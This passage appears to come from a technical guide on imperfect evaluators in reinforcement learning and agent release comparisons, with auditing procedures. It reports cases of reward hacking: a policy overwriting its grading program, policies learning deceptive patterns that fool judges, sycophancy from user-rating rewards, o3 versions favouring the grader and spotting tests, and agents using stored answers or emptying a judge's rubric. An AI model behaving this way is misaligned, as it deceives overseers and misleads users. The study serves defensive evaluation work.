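An evaluator's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. When a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, the policy's accuracy levelled off too low. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse policy, probably because its rewards pushed the policy to overshoot or undershoot. The outcome also depends on what the policy already tends to write. The word that ruined Qwen's base model had no effect on a version already trained to follow instructions,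 because that version never used it.

An exploitable error also has to be rewarded reliably to do its full damage. When the researchers made the most destructive error occur only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. An answer with the word then received an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for every correct answer. When the error occurred 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

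Systematic false rejections are usually less harmful because the policy can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The exception is a checker that rejects every answer on some subject, because the policy then gets no signal on that subject.

These were artificial faults in a simple task, but real evaluators have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers. In 5 of 10 runs, the policy collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into outputs that contained no work. Training the judge to reject the known triggers prevented this kind of collapse, but a new search found other triggers that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. It did so in 99.9% of attempts, and only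 1.2% of its solutions were correct.

By contrast, training against weak test suites that the model could not exploit raised its reward by 8.4 points in one experiment but changed its accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2. The training did not harm the model, but a developer who saw only the reward would have thought it had improved.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually choose a learned reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy isn't enough, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are for the outputs the policy is likely to write, and accuracy measures only their order.

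Suppose one reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores all of a policy's usual answers between 0.500 and 0.501. Another misjudges some answers that the policy almost never writes, but gives its usual good answers 0.8 and its usual bad ones 0.3. The second will teach much faster. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, V, the variance of the scores over outputs sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the policy's average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

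1 / V^(1/3).

If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times as long. For a simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. That is an extreme case, but in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward because its scores for different outputs were further apart.

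A reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's badly, so developers have to measure the variance of its rewards on outputs from the policy they intend to train. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes two simple measures for judges. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that get the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all outputs get the same reward. If four answers score 7, 7, 7 and 8, three of the six pairs are tied, but the group is not uniform. A uniform group gives the policy no training signal. Landesberg's judge tied two thirds of pairs, so it would provide a weak training signal even if it made no mistakes.

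Accuracy still matters, but it only roughly predicts how well an evaluator works as a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those at 92% or more improved it. Yet one answer checker that was far more accurate than its rival added only 0.8 points when developers used it as the reward. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests for their Python problems with a model that predicted the test results. In a single run with each evaluator, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.900 from running the tests, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

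### When the reward rises and quality falls

Overoptimization means training on a proxy reward past the point where it improves the true reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies on the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

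d × (α − β × log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model.

A natural remedy is a judge that reasons before it scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge and smaller Qwen3 judges trained to copy it. Policies trained on judges that didn't reason followed the earlier pattern whatever the judge's size, reaching the top score of 9 from the training judge while the trusted judge's scores fell.

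Policies trained on reasoning judges seemed to do far better, because the trusted judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, a small Llama model, they found that it had learned one deceptive pattern that fooled both judges. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 on that creative writing benchmark. Rewriting the trusted judge's instructions to target the pattern did not stop it.

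Agreement measured before training did not predict any of this. The largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the trusted judge, slightly higher than the 85.9 of the smallest reasoning judge whose policy fooled the trusted judge. The reasoning judges had also learned from the trusted judge's reasoning. When the researchers left that step out, the policies fooled only the judge they trained on. So a stronger judge with the same lineage is poor at detecting when a policy has learned to fool its evaluator, and the policy's success in fooling GPT-4.1 suggests that a judge from another family may not be enough either.

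An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them, tailoring its output to a language-model judge. The system got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts used for grading, had leaked or were predictable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve a judge's score. The loop found a prompt that made the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases, which raised the score without adding anything to the explanations. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

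*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never found the other two. A short trial run that shows no reward hacking may therefore have stopped too early.

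A stronger judge also can't make up for a bad rubric. In medical training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria the answers had not met. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good.

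### Calibrated rewards

A judge can return the probability that an answer is correct instead of a plain verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* with a model made by their own company, FuturixAI. The model averages its probabilities over both orders of the options, and a correction fitted to 1,024 labelled answers then calibrates them.

With this reward, which never used the answer key, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the gain came from the reward. The evaluator's calibration error on the policy's own outputs was 0.074, about half that of a conventional judge built on the same base model.

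It is less clear that calibration caused the success. If a judge overrates every answer in a group by the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes the error. Calibration can help only by changing how much the scores in a group vary, or how strongly the policy learns from one problem compared with another. The paper's prediction that its reward would train a better policy than the conventional judge was part of a hypothesis that the paper rates as only partly supported.

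The judge was also least reliable on problems that the untrained model usually failed, where the policy had the most room to improve. It gave answers to these problems an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training on these problems alone brought the policy to 74.1% with the judge's scores and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

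### Rewards the policy generates itself

When there is no answer key, a policy can answer each question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. The rewards can be accurate even when most of these labels are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If a policy gives eight different wrong answers and one of them becomes the label, the other seven are still correctly marked wrong.

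On small sets of questions, the method has produced large gains. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a hard competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. In longer training on large datasets, the method eventually fails because the policy can also earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In a comparison of such rewards, all of them collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

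A model can stop solving many problems without its average accuracy falling. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, yet average accuracy held steady or rose, presumably because the policies became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

A small amount of outside evidence can help a lot. Labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, a program that checked formal proofs of the most common answer brought average results to 35.40%, close to the 35.56% from true rewards.

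### People as the reward

Human approval has the same weakness. If training makes a policy's wrong answers more convincing, reviewers accept more of them, so approval rises even though the policy is no more accurate.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on reading questions and programming tasks with rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People approved of the trained models' answers more often and accepted more wrong ones, but the models were no better at the tasks. Researchers who later reviewed the code reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistically easy to game, and found no such effect after correcting one of the experiments. They did not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, so the experiment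 is still useful for describing the risk, but less useful for measuring it.

A clearer case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

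OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was little help because it largely measured whether people liked the answers, as the new reward did, and the testers' unease was the only evidence of a different kind.

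### Models that learn to side with the grader

So far, the policy has only needed to repeat whatever earned a reward. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward, which would let it exploit grading errors it has never encountered before. Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They trained two copies of a saved version of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then did a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The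 first copy should keep the promise if it follows its developers and break it if it follows the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
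| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's preference in both cases, and the gap between the two cases grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the average influence of the grader's preferences also grew during training, while the influence of other parties' preferences changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. OpenAI did not release these versions, so the figures don't describe the finished product. In a separate test, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks, and the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

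A model of this kind may also do well on the checks used to assess a training run. Højmark and colleagues show cases in which models recognised the question of whom to follow as a test and chose the answer they expected evaluators to want. Good scores on recognisable tests are therefore weaker evidence when a model has had a lot of this training.

### Checking a training run

A developer who trains on an imperfect evaluator can limit the damage by checking the policy as it changes:

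1. Before training, sample several outputs per task from the policy and label them. Use them to measure J and the tie rate. Check that the evaluator rejects outputs that contain no work, and put the grading files where the agent can't change them.
2. Choose a trusted score that rests on a different kind of evidence from the reward, such as hidden tests, system records or expert labels. Calculate it throughout training but give it no weight in the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with the answer key. Include some tasks that look like ordinary use.
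3. Every 50 or 100 steps, read the outputs with the highest rewards and a random sample of the rest. Look for phrases, formats or habits that are becoming more common, and check whether the outputs that have them are worse than the others. The reader shouldn't see the judge's scores. In the study of eight biases, an AI auditor working without them flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.
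4. Measure the false acceptance rate again on the new outputs. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, so a rise is a warning. It isn't proof of exploitation, because a stronger policy also makes mistakes that are harder to spot.
5. Stop if the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls. Decide in advance how large a fall counts. If about 70% of outputs are good, comparing two separate samples of 100 has a margin of about 13 points, and two samples of 400 about 6. Using the same tasks each time usually narrows this.
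6. Go back to the last version saved before the two scores parted, repair the evaluator, and continue from there.

A developer could mix the trusted evaluator into the reward instead of making the repair. Egashira and colleagues tried this with a perfect checker. Using it on one step in ten was enough to rescue runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger alongside correct work. A developer who takes this approach also needs a new trusted score, because the policy is now learning to satisfy the old one.

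## Comparing agent versions and rechecking the evaluator

Developers also change agents without training them, by swapping the underlying model, rewriting the prompt or adding a tool. They then run the old and new versions on the same tasks and release the new one if the judge accepts more of its work. This comparison is fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes equally often on both versions' work. Otherwise, the judge's leniency can raise one version's score more than the other's.

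### How changed error rates distort a comparison

If a judge's error rates are the same for both agent versions, the gain it measures is only J times the true gain. In the running example, if the new version is correct on 36% of attempts, up from 30%, the judge measures a gain of 3 percentage points instead of 6.

Now suppose the new version is no better, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 40%. The acceptance rate rises from 55% to 58.5%, a false gain of 3.5 points. If the developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates, she gets an estimated success rate of (0.585 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 37%, which doubles the false gain to 7 points.

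In general, let ΔFA and ΔFR be the changes in the two error rates between versions, and S_new the share of the new version's outputs that are correct. The changes shift the new version's acceptance rate by

δ = (1 − S_new) × ΔFA − S_new × ΔFR.

The comparison then comes out as

judged gain = J_old × true gain + δ,

gain after correction with the old error rates = true gain + δ / J_old.

The correction restores the part of the true gain that a weak judge misses, but it also enlarges δ by dividing it by J_old. When two versions are nearly equal in quality, there is little missed gain to restore, so the correction mostly makes the estimate worse. The uncorrected acceptance rate can also move in the wrong direction. If the new version were correct on only 24% of attempts and the judge accepted 45% of its errors, the acceptance rate would rise by 0.8 points even though the agent's accuracy had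 fallen by 6 points.

Checking that the error rates have stayed the same before reusing them takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 45%, a developer would need about 1,500 labelled bad outputs from each version, and with that many labels she could compare the versions directly.

### Why stronger agents are harder to judge

A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are often harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge solutions from all 15. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how often judges rejected wrong answers using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

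The weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while the stronger ones tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in three subject areas, so a preference shared among Qwen models is unlikely to be the main cause. These judges had no answer key, and Gupta and Joshi say that a similar decline in checkers with one is still a hypothesis.

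### A study of 20 upgrades

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how this affects release decisions. Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all running the same simple agent program with different models, settings or program versions. Three judges read each bug report and patch for 250 tasks without seeing the tests, and Li checked their verdicts against the recorded test results. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges.

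| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, median agent | 66% | 66% | 40% |
| False acceptance, range across agents | 7.5–95% | 9.5–90% | 2–69% |
| False rejection, median agent | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Average error in the gain, uncorrected | 3.3 points | 2.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Average error in the gain, corrected with old error rates | 20.3 points | 21.8 points | 16.5 points |

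On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which judges accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82.

The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall but were less dependable on individual upgrades. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's 95% interval showed an improvement that the test results could not establish. In three others, the judge missed an improvement that the tests did establish. One new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points lower than its predecessor on the tests, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4, but GPT-6 Sol's scores put it 9.6 points ahead. The eight improvements may still be real, since six of the new versions scored somewhat higher on the tests, but the evidence was too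 weak to justify the judges' level of certainty.

Correcting the judges with the old version's error rates increased the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Without the correction, two errors partly offset each other. Changes in the judges' error rates added about 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain, while weak discrimination hid about 4 points of real gain, so the judges overstated gains by only 2.8 points on average. The correction removed the effect of weak discrimination but magnified the effect of the changed error rates. The judges' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any shift by roughly 2.6 to 5.3.

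The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so it would have done some of the damage even if the judges' errors had not depended on the version. In simulations of such judges, it increased the average error 1.7 times, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges.

The damage also varies a lot between judges and tasks. The correction raised the average error of a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, only from 3.5 points to 5.2, though this covers only the patches it assessed before it stopped responding. For 15 evaluators of web agents, the average error rose from 4.3 points to 6.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar contrast between school subjects. One judge had nearly the same J for two models' answers to maths questions, 0.64 and 0.67, but its J on biology questions was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. In biology, a comparison that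 used one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

### How far to trust these results

Li's finding is observational. The stronger agents also used different models and may have written patches in a different style, so their greater ability may not be what misled the judges. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, false acceptance again rose with success rate (correlation 0.94). The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the first agent program, but the follow-up reused the same 250 tasks.

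The tests are also sometimes wrong. Li gave GPT-5.5 the official fix and asked it to review a sample of patches. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, so some of the "false" acceptances may have been right. Such contradictions were no more common for stronger agents, which suggests that bad tests don't explain the trend. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human had labelled the patches when the paper appeared.

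A persuasive final message from the agent can't be the cause either, because the judges saw only the patches. In a randomised test, Li added the agent's final message to the patch, and false acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is consistent with no effect.

In a second dataset, of customer-service conversations, Li traced part of the error to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit of calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which company policy forbade. Claude did this in every conversation, and its successful retail conversations averaged 7.4 violations, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. According to the database records, GPT-4o was 9 points behind Claude on retail tasks, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored it 17.8 points ahead. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

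GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy. The records measured only whether the customer got the correct result, while the judge was also told to consider policy. A developer has to decide whether policy should count before she can say which agent is better. A new version of a single agent could just as easily start behaving like this.

Satisfaction ratings don't reliably show whether an agent completed the customer's task. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, nearly the same failure rate as in the whole sample.

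The same paper shows that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the size of the gap between agents. A judge that did check whether the task got done ranked 25 agent configurations almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. It favoured the worse agent in less than 1% of pairs whose success rates were at least 10 points apart, but in 31% of closer pairs. Averaging four judges didn't change that 31% error rate, while refusing to rank pairs whose judged gap was within the noise cut it to 15%. The reference scores were also uncertain, with only about 150 conversations per agent, so some of the 31% may be errors in the reference. Most upgrades are close pairs, though, and a good overall ranking is weak evidence that a judge can rank those correctly.

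### What rescoring old outputs can detect

A provider can update a model without telling anyone, so a common safeguard is to keep a fixed set of old outputs with human labels, often called anchors, and have the judge rescore them from time to time. If its scores move away from the labels, the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of outputs. The new judge's average scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher on most criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, one of them rescored after every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new outputs. With 50 anchors and rescoring a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

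The statistical test matters as well. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Yitao Li instead used a kind of running bet. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, after each rescored anchor, multiplies it by

1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap),

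where the gap is the judge's score minus the human one, rescaled, and λ is a bet size chosen from earlier scores only. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the developer looks. Ten such bets, covering five criteria and both directions, have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm between them. In the experiment, 2 of 60 unchanged runs raised one.

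This method cannot detect a change in the agent. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can affect the result. This helps explain a sudden fall in scores. When Yitao Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, checking the anchors correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. But suppose the new agent's wrong answers are more convincing. The judge in the running example will accept 45% of them, but the anchor results will look normal because it will still accept 40% of the old wrong answers.

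### The paired audit

To find out whether the new version is better, a developer needs labels on what it produces now. A paired audit gets them efficiently:

1. Draw tasks at random from the ones that matter for the release, without looking at the judge's verdicts.
2. Run both versions on each task, and get a trusted label for both outputs. A human labeller shouldn't know which version produced which.
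3. Score each task +1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is the estimated gain.
4. Calculate the standard error as √((d − g²) / n), where d is the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ, g is the estimated gain and n is the number of tasks.

If two versions run on the same 200 tasks, their outcomes differ on 25% of them, and the gain is 5 points, the 95% margin is about ±7 points. Testing each version on a separate set of 200 tasks would give about ±10 points when each succeeds roughly half the time. Using the same tasks narrows the margin because versions of one agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the measured gain depends much less on which tasks the developer drew.

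Confirming a small gain still takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain on future tasks, the developer needs about 780 tasks, each with two labels. For a 10-point gain, she needs about 190. If she cares only about a fixed pool of 300 tasks, she can detect a 5-point gain by labelling about 217 of them, but the result is weaker evidence about tasks outside the pool.

A judge saves little of this work. Jiapeng Li simulated audits of 80 coding tasks and used tuned prediction-powered inference to combine the audit labels with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks. This narrowed the average 95% interval from 14.9 points to 14.2, or about 5%. The untuned method widened it to 19.8 points. For web agents, the tuned method saved 13%.

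Only tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails carry information about the gain, and the coding judges were worse than usual at telling good from bad on those tasks. The median correlation between judged and true differences was 0.21. Its square is about 0.04, far below the 0.2 at which Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use. Labelling more of the tasks where the judge's two verdicts differed didn't help.

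But the audit did protect against the judge's changing errors. Its intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time with 80 tasks, while the judge's own intervals did so in 80% of comparisons. With only 20 tasks, the audit's figure fell to about 90%, and Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum. Where a program can label every output, as with these coding tasks, the developer should run it on all of them. The judge is more useful for deciding which candidate versions to audit.

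### Agents that keep the changes a judge likes

Some agents rewrite their own prompts or tools and keep each change that raises a judge's score. Every accepted change creates a new version of the agent, so the judge's measured error rates go out of date as the loop runs. The loop also tends to select changes that make those error rates worse. Suppose the agent accepts four edits that improve nothing, and each raises the judge's false acceptance rate by 5 points by making wrong answers more convincing. The judge's acceptance rate climbs from 55% to 69%, while the agent is still right 30% of the time. A developer using the old error rates would estimate that the agent was right 58% of the time.

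*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on several months of running such loops, describes one that rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop kept versions that came closer to the reference ratings. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the placeholder. In another case, agents found stored answers and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%.

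The paper's remedy is to put fixed checks beside the judge and give them the final say. In its system, a change survives only if

M = 1, T = 1 and R_new ≥ R_old,

where M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if a judge approves it, and R is the measured pass rate on a set of tasks. The judge can't overrule a failed check. A check that the output contained valid ratings would have stopped the empty rubric. The part of the system that proposes changes also can't apply them or open the test files. A held-out set of tasks gives a warning when the pass rate rises only on the tasks used for improvement. "Canary" tasks, which no honest agent can pass, reveal cheating when an agent passes them.

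The separation of roles and the mechanical checks are sensible and take little effort, but the rule has gaps. For free-form work, a language model judges whether each task passes, so R also contains that model's errors. The rule also compares each change only with the version before it, so small losses hidden by noise could add up. Comparing against the last audited version would catch this sooner. The evidence is one team's experience on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, without a controlled comparison.

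Fixed checks also find only the failures someone planned for. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a free check for conversations that broke off early. It caught all of them, but they made up only 3.5% of 1,485 failures. A self-modifying agent therefore needs fixed checks on every change and an occasional paired audit.

### When to audit again and when to withdraw the evaluator

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend auditing when something changes, instead of on fixed dates. The triggers they list are a new judge or user simulator, a different set of candidate agents, and candidates that are nearly equal. The schedule below adds a few more.

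| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings changed, or may have | Rescore the anchors. Then label a random sample of current outputs and measure both error rates again. |
| A new agent version is up for release | Run a paired audit on at least 40 tasks, and more if a small gain would decide the release. |
| The agent has new tools, tasks or users | Draw the audit from the new work, and replace anchors that no longer resemble it. |
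| A self-modifying agent has kept ten changes, or its score has jumped | Run a paired audit against the last audited version. |
| Nothing has visibly changed | Keep rescoring anchors, and label a few random outputs each week. |

The ten changes and the weekly sample are only starting points. An agent that issues refunds needs more frequent checks than one that drafts internal notes.

After each audit, the developer should record both error rates for each version. If false acceptance on the new version's work is above the limit she set, she should stop using the judge to approve work that nobody reads. Its rejections may still be reliable enough to send work back. If the audit's interval excludes the gain estimated from the judge's verdicts, as the test results did for that Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration, she should stop using the judge to compare those versions and read the outputs where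 its verdicts differ from the labels. A habit like the one in the customer-service conversations may explain the difference, and a clearer rubric may fix it.

If J is still indistinguishable from 0 after the judge has scored about 100 good and 100 bad current outputs, the developer should replace the judge. If an agent passes a canary task, she should stop the loop and return to the last audited version, because every later score is suspect. Whenever she replaces the judge, she also has to rescore the old agent version with the new one, because scores from different judges can't show which version is better.
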